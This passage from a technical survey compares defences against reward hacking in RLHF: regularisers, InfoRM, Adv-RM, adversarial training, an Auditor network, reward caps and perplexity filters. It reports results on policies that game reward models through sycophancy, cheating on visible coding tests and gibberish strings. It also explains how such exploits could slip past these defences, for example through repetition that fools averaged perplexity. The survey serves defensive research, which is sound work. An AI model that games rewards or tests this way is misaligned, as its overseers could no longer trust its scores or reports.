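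The main test was ordinary PPO on Alpaca-7B, with proxy reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter gold scorer. Behaviour-supported training reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, while most of the alternatives, which included a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, overoptimised. It also kept improving at KL divergences where KL-penalised runs had already overoptimised. It adds negligible compute because one network does both jobs, but it needs PPO's value network, which GRPO lacks.

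Of the policy-side methods, this method looks the most likely to catch gibberish. A probability of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to 9.2 nats, and the string that Kwa and colleagues found averaged about 10 nats per token under its reference policy. The check also happens inside the reward model, so it could apply to the tokens a mapping produces. A KL penalty on the policy's own tokens can't do that, because a one-to-one relabelling leaves the divergence unchanged.

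Repetition could still get past this defence, because later copies of a repeated fragment are easy to predict and so count as supported. PPO also uses predictions from later positions when it estimates a token's advantage. At a common setting (λ = 0.95), the prediction immediately after the token gets only 5% of the weight. A few unsupported tokens at the start of a long, predictable, high-scoring repeat might therefore receive a much weaker penalty than the theory suggests.

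From the first step of a token-mapping run, nearly every response would contain unsupported tokens, so training would have almost no supported responses to reinforce.

### Counting similar tokens as close

Na and colleagues object that KL ignores meaning, and they replace it with a Wasserstein distance. This is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each move as the amount of probability times the distance between the two tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent them inside the model). Suppose the reference policy always writes "cat", and "kitten" is 1 unit away from "cat" while "table" is 5 units away. Shifting 20% of the probability to "kitten" gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.2, and shifting it to "table" gives 1. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases.

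An exact calculation over a whole vocabulary would be too slow, so Na and colleagues add a smoothing term, keep only each policy's 128 most probable tokens plus the one written, and consider only each token's 512 nearest neighbours. With these changes, a training step takes 2.5% longer than with KL.

All the tests used ordinary training. GPT-4 preferred the Wasserstein-trained 2-billion-parameter model to the KL-trained one in 60.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.6% on dialogue. For a 7-billion-parameter summariser, the figure was 53.2%, close to even.

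The Wasserstein penalty is probably the least promising of the policy-side methods against gibberish. An exact Wasserstein distance cannot exceed the largest distance between two tokens, however improbable the new token is. Under KL, always writing a token with a reference probability of $e^{-50}$ gives a penalty of 50 nats, five times the penalty for a token with a probability of $e^{-10}$. Under Wasserstein, the two penalties are the same if both tokens are equally far from what the reference policy would have written. The approximation that Na and colleagues use may behave differently at the extremes, but in their runs the scaled Wasserstein penalty also tended to be lower than the KL penalty. A token mapping would make matters worse, because "cat" and "kitten" would turn into two unrelated tokens before they reached the reward model.

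### InfoRM and its latent space

InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies an information bottleneck to the reward model's internal representation of a response. The bottleneck keeps information that helps predict preferences and discards as much of the rest as possible. This is meant to remove incidental features such as length.

In a 2025 follow-up, the same group added a penalty on the policy. They treat the starting policy's responses as a cloud of points in the compressed space, with centre $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and penalise a new response at point $z$ according to its Mahalanobis distance:

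$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A response that looks unlike anything the starting policy writes should therefore lose reward even if its raw score is high.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2024 version of InfoRM, which lacks the distance penalty, with several other defences under ordinary PPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, InfoRM reduced sycophancy from 67.6% to 43.7%, while a KL penalty reduced it to 53.8%. But InfoRM's helpfulness score was 65.2, lower than the 70.1 for the KL penalty and the 79.2 for PPO with no defence.

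Whether the distance penalty would catch gibberish depends on whether the bottleneck keeps the information that distinguishes it from readable text. If the compressed summary of a page of code fragments is far from the cloud, the penalty could be very large. But the bottleneck is trained on preference data in which both the chosen and rejected responses are readable, so it may discard that information.

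### An attacker trained on disagreement

Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, begins by attacking the reward model and then trains a new one on the successful attacks. The attacker is a language model that learns by reinforcement learning to find responses that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and a second reward model $R_2$ scores very low. Both scores are first put on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker's own reward is

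$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the starting policy's responses to the prompt get from $R_1$. The constant $C$ is meant to make a response below the threshold always worth less than one above it. (The appendix lists $C$ as −25, which would turn the deduction into a bonus, so the code presumably adds it.)

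The researchers set λ to 8, 10 or 12, so the second model's score affects the attacker's reward far more than the target's score does. With λ at 10, the attacker's reward is −9 for a good answer that both models score at 1, and 31 for a bad answer that scores 1 on the target and −3 on the second model. But a bad answer that both models overrate at 3 gets −27, so the attacker learns to avoid errors that the two models share.

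Disagreement was informative only at the extremes. Its correlation with gold reward was −0.70 for the attacker's responses but only −0.05 for ordinary ones, so subtracting a disagreement penalty during normal training would mostly add noise. The researchers therefore use disagreement to search for bad examples instead of penalising it directly.

The Adv-RM attack was first tested on 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Under the strict test, an attack succeeded if the target model scored the response above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps in synonyms, never succeeded, and training an ordinary policy for three times too long succeeded 1.3% of the time.

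They then attacked three large models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Here an attack succeeded if the target model ranked the adversarial response above a normal one and a separate judge ranked the normal one higher.

| Target | Flaw the attacker found | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
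| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | High scores for gibberish inside a long response | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | High scores for text without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

With human judges, the synonym attack and the overtrained policies succeeded 13–24% of the time. Llama 405B's 24% on the gibberish row is odd next to the human figure. The researchers suspect that the same attacks can work on language models used as judges, which is a good reason not to rely on those models alone when testing exploits.

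To repair the reward model, they pair each successful attack with an above-average response from the starting policy and label the attack as rejected. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch, then repeat the whole process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs hurt the final policy, perhaps because the attacks are too similar to one another.

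Policies then trained against the new reward model in ordinary RLHF kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. The best gold reward in the synthetic test rose only slightly, so the main gain was that quality held up for longer. The new model also scored slightly higher on RewardBench, at 84.0 against 83.3. The full process took 672 A100 GPU-hours instead of 224. Each round takes as much compute as an ordinary RLHF run because it includes training both an attacker and a new reward model.

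A reward model trained with Adv-RM would probably give some gibberish low scores, because Adv-RM's attacker found some. That attacker started from fluent text, though, whereas TOMPA starts from nonsense, so the two searches could find very different exploits. The attack's failure after two rounds shows that this particular attacker could no longer find exploits. A developer worried about token-space attacks could add TOMPA's strings to the rejected responses, but nobody has published a test of this.

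### Training against several attacks at once

Tamber and colleagues get their bad examples without training an attacker. During reward-model training they damage a response slightly, for example by misspelling a word, inserting an unrelated sentence or making a token swap that the gradient suggests. The damaged version $\tilde y$ shouldn't score higher than the original $y$, so they add a penalty when it does:

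$$w\,\max\big(0,\;r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

If the original scores 2 and the damaged version scores 2.5, the penalty is $0.25w$. If the damaged version scores 1.5, there is no penalty. Another term shifts the token embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the training loss, and trains the model to rank the two responses correctly despite this change. The combined method uses all of these, but applies only one randomly chosen kind of damage to each response to save compute.

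The attacks targeted 3-billion-parameter reward models on 100 prompts, with three rejected responses for each. Before the attack, the models had ranked the responses to all these prompts correctly. The step counts are averages in which a failed attack counts as 512 steps, the maximum.

| Attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, combined training | Average steps, ordinary | Average steps, combined |
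|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and moved, repeated or deleted words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Replacement words that fit the context | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% | – | – |

Gradient-guided swaps still succeeded against the retrained model about two times in three, but successful attacks took an average of about 141 steps, up from 73. The defence was therefore useful but far from robust. Attacks that substituted words that fit the context succeeded almost every time.

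Protection against one kind of attack didn't reliably carry over to another. For reward models, training only on the embedding perturbations cut the success rate of gradient-guided swaps by less than 3 percentage points. Training only on gradient-guided swaps cut their success rate to 68.3%, but the attack that misspells and moves words still succeeded 73.7% of the time. Testing a defence only against the attack it was trained on therefore makes it look more robust than it is.

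The combined method also helped in ordinary RLHF. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against each reward model, with a KL penalty weight of 0.01 or 0.02, and used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the policies' answers. At a weight of 0.02, the policy from the strongest setting won 45.8% of comparisons against the policy from the ordinary reward model and lost 38.9%. The policies trained against the robust models also stayed closer to the reference policy.

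On held-out comparisons, a static measure, the strongest setting had a higher loss than both the medium setting and the ordinary reward model. This is partly because Tamber and colleagues chose the medium strength of each component to minimise held-out loss. They tuned these strengths on the 3-billion-parameter model and reused them on the larger one. A heavier penalty for rewarding damaged text also leaves the model less free to fit the ordinary comparisons.

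Even so, policies trained against the strongest and medium settings did about equally well, and both beat the policy from the ordinary reward model. A static test measures how well the reward model ranks existing responses. RLHF training pushes the policy towards new responses that the reward model overrates, so a small loss of accuracy on existing text can be worth accepting.

The token-swap result is the most relevant to gibberish. Each training example is one small edit away from a real response, so the method mainly lowers the reward for the first steps away from readable text. That would help if an ordinary policy drifted gradually into nonsense. But TOMPA's strings are thousands of edits from any real response, and the training includes no examples that far from real responses.

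### A detector inside the reward model

Beigi and colleagues propose Adversarial Reward Auditing, which leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a detector called the Auditor, a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations just before the final score to estimate the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. It trains against a Hacker, a language model that earns reward for high scores and loses reward when the Auditor flags its responses.

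A high-scoring response from the Hacker might simply be good, so Beigi and colleagues use a suspicion score to choose examples of exploitation. They calculate the response's excess, which is how far it outscores the preferred answer divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. They also measure how well the response's activations align with the direction from rejected to preferred. If the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's response 4, the excess is 2. With an alignment of 0.2 out of a maximum of 1, the suspicion score is $(1-0.2)\times 2=1.6$.

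During the real training run, the Auditor's estimate shrinks the reward:

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=R(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}.$$

The reward model gave almost identical scores to 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, but the Auditor gave the genuine responses an average of 0.89 and the exploits an average of 0.21. GPT-4, which could read only the text, gave them averages of 0.78 and 0.34. With γ at 2, a response that scores 10 keeps 7.9 points if the Auditor gives it 0.89 and 0.4 points if the Auditor gives it 0.21.

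The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. "Gaming" is the share of coding answers in which the model cheats on the visible tests, and "solved" is the share that pass the hidden tests.

| Defence | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| None (PPO) | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| InfoRM (2024) | 43.7% | 65.2 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
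| Reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retraining on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The comparison with retraining is the most informative, because both methods start from the same Hacker's responses. Training a detector on these responses worked much better than using them to repair the reward model. The whole process took about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs. It requires access to the reward model's activations, so it doesn't suit a reward model available only through a service.

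Multiplying by 0.05 lowers a flagged response's reward only if that reward is positive. A reward of −10 would rise to −0.5. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the gate makes sense only after the scores have been shifted to be positive. Beigi and colleagues don't discuss this problem, but their cut-off of 0.85 for a "high" reward suggests that they rescaled their scores. Without that step, the gate would have raised the reward for the TOMPA policy's early gibberish, which scored around −18.

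The existing Auditor was probably never trained on anything like TOMPA's output, because Beigi and colleagues give the Hacker a KL penalty to keep its language plausible and prevent degenerate text. The Auditor also generalises unevenly. When trained on sycophancy, it recognised length exploits fairly well (an AUC of 0.75 or above, where 0.5 is chance), but transfer between either of these and code gaming gave only 0.55–0.62. Gibberish differs more from all three than they do from one another.

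Training an Auditor on gibberish would be fairly easy, because strings that outscore good answers by a wide margin would stand out on the excess measure. But the gated reward is still a score, so an attacker could run TOMPA against it. Only that test would show whether the Auditor also fails on some inputs.

### Caps and input checks

A cap on the reward removes the incentive to push a good score to an absurd one, but it doesn't separate good responses from bad ones below the cap. Dai and colleagues tested a form of PPO that holds the proxy reward near a chosen limit. The proxy reward stayed there, but the gold reward kept changing and training was unstable. Beigi and colleagues found that exploits and genuine responses overlapped almost completely at high rewards. The coding responses above 0.85 included 303 exploits and 2 genuine answers, so clipping the score couldn't have separated them.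 Tiwari and colleagues' policies exploited process rewards that had a built-in maximum.

A cap could still help against TOMPA-style strings in ordinary training. If good answers score 25 and the cap is also 25, a policy that already writes good answers gains nothing by switching to gibberish that would score 43 without the cap. Tian and colleagues' capped control run is consistent with this, although an ordinary policy might not have found the long exploit even without a cap.

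A perplexity filter would catch a string of unrelated tokens, but repetition can hide that string if the filter averages over the whole response. For example, 48 tokens at 10 nats each followed by 2,000 very predictable ones can average 0.25 nats per token, a perplexity of about 1.3, which is lower than that of normal prose. A filter that checked short windows would measure a perplexity of about 22,000 at the start, and a simple test for repetition would catch the rest.

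Neither check would stop readable exploits, such as the low-perplexity strings in the AdvJudge-Zero study. Removing special tokens would stop at most one TOMPA attack, the one whose outputs are full of placeholders.

### Which tests each defence has faced

The last column is a judgement from the mechanism, not a result.

| Defence | Optimised tokens | Readable or learned attacks | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Would it notice gibberish? |
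|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularisation | No | No | Yes, including a judge-hacking run | Only while the reward is steep |
| Behaviour-supported regularisation | No | No | Yes | Probably, except for long repeats |
| Wasserstein regularisation | No | No | Yes | Less than KL would |
| InfoRM | No | No | Yes, for the 2024 version | Unclear; depends on what the bottleneck keeps |
| Adv-RM | No | Yes, including some gibberish | Yes | The kinds its attacker can reach |
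| Combined adversarial training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near real responses, less so far away |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not without new training examples |
| Reward cap | No | No | Yes | No, but it limits the gain |
| Perplexity and special-token checks | No | No direct test of a filter | No | Often, if they check short windows and repetition |
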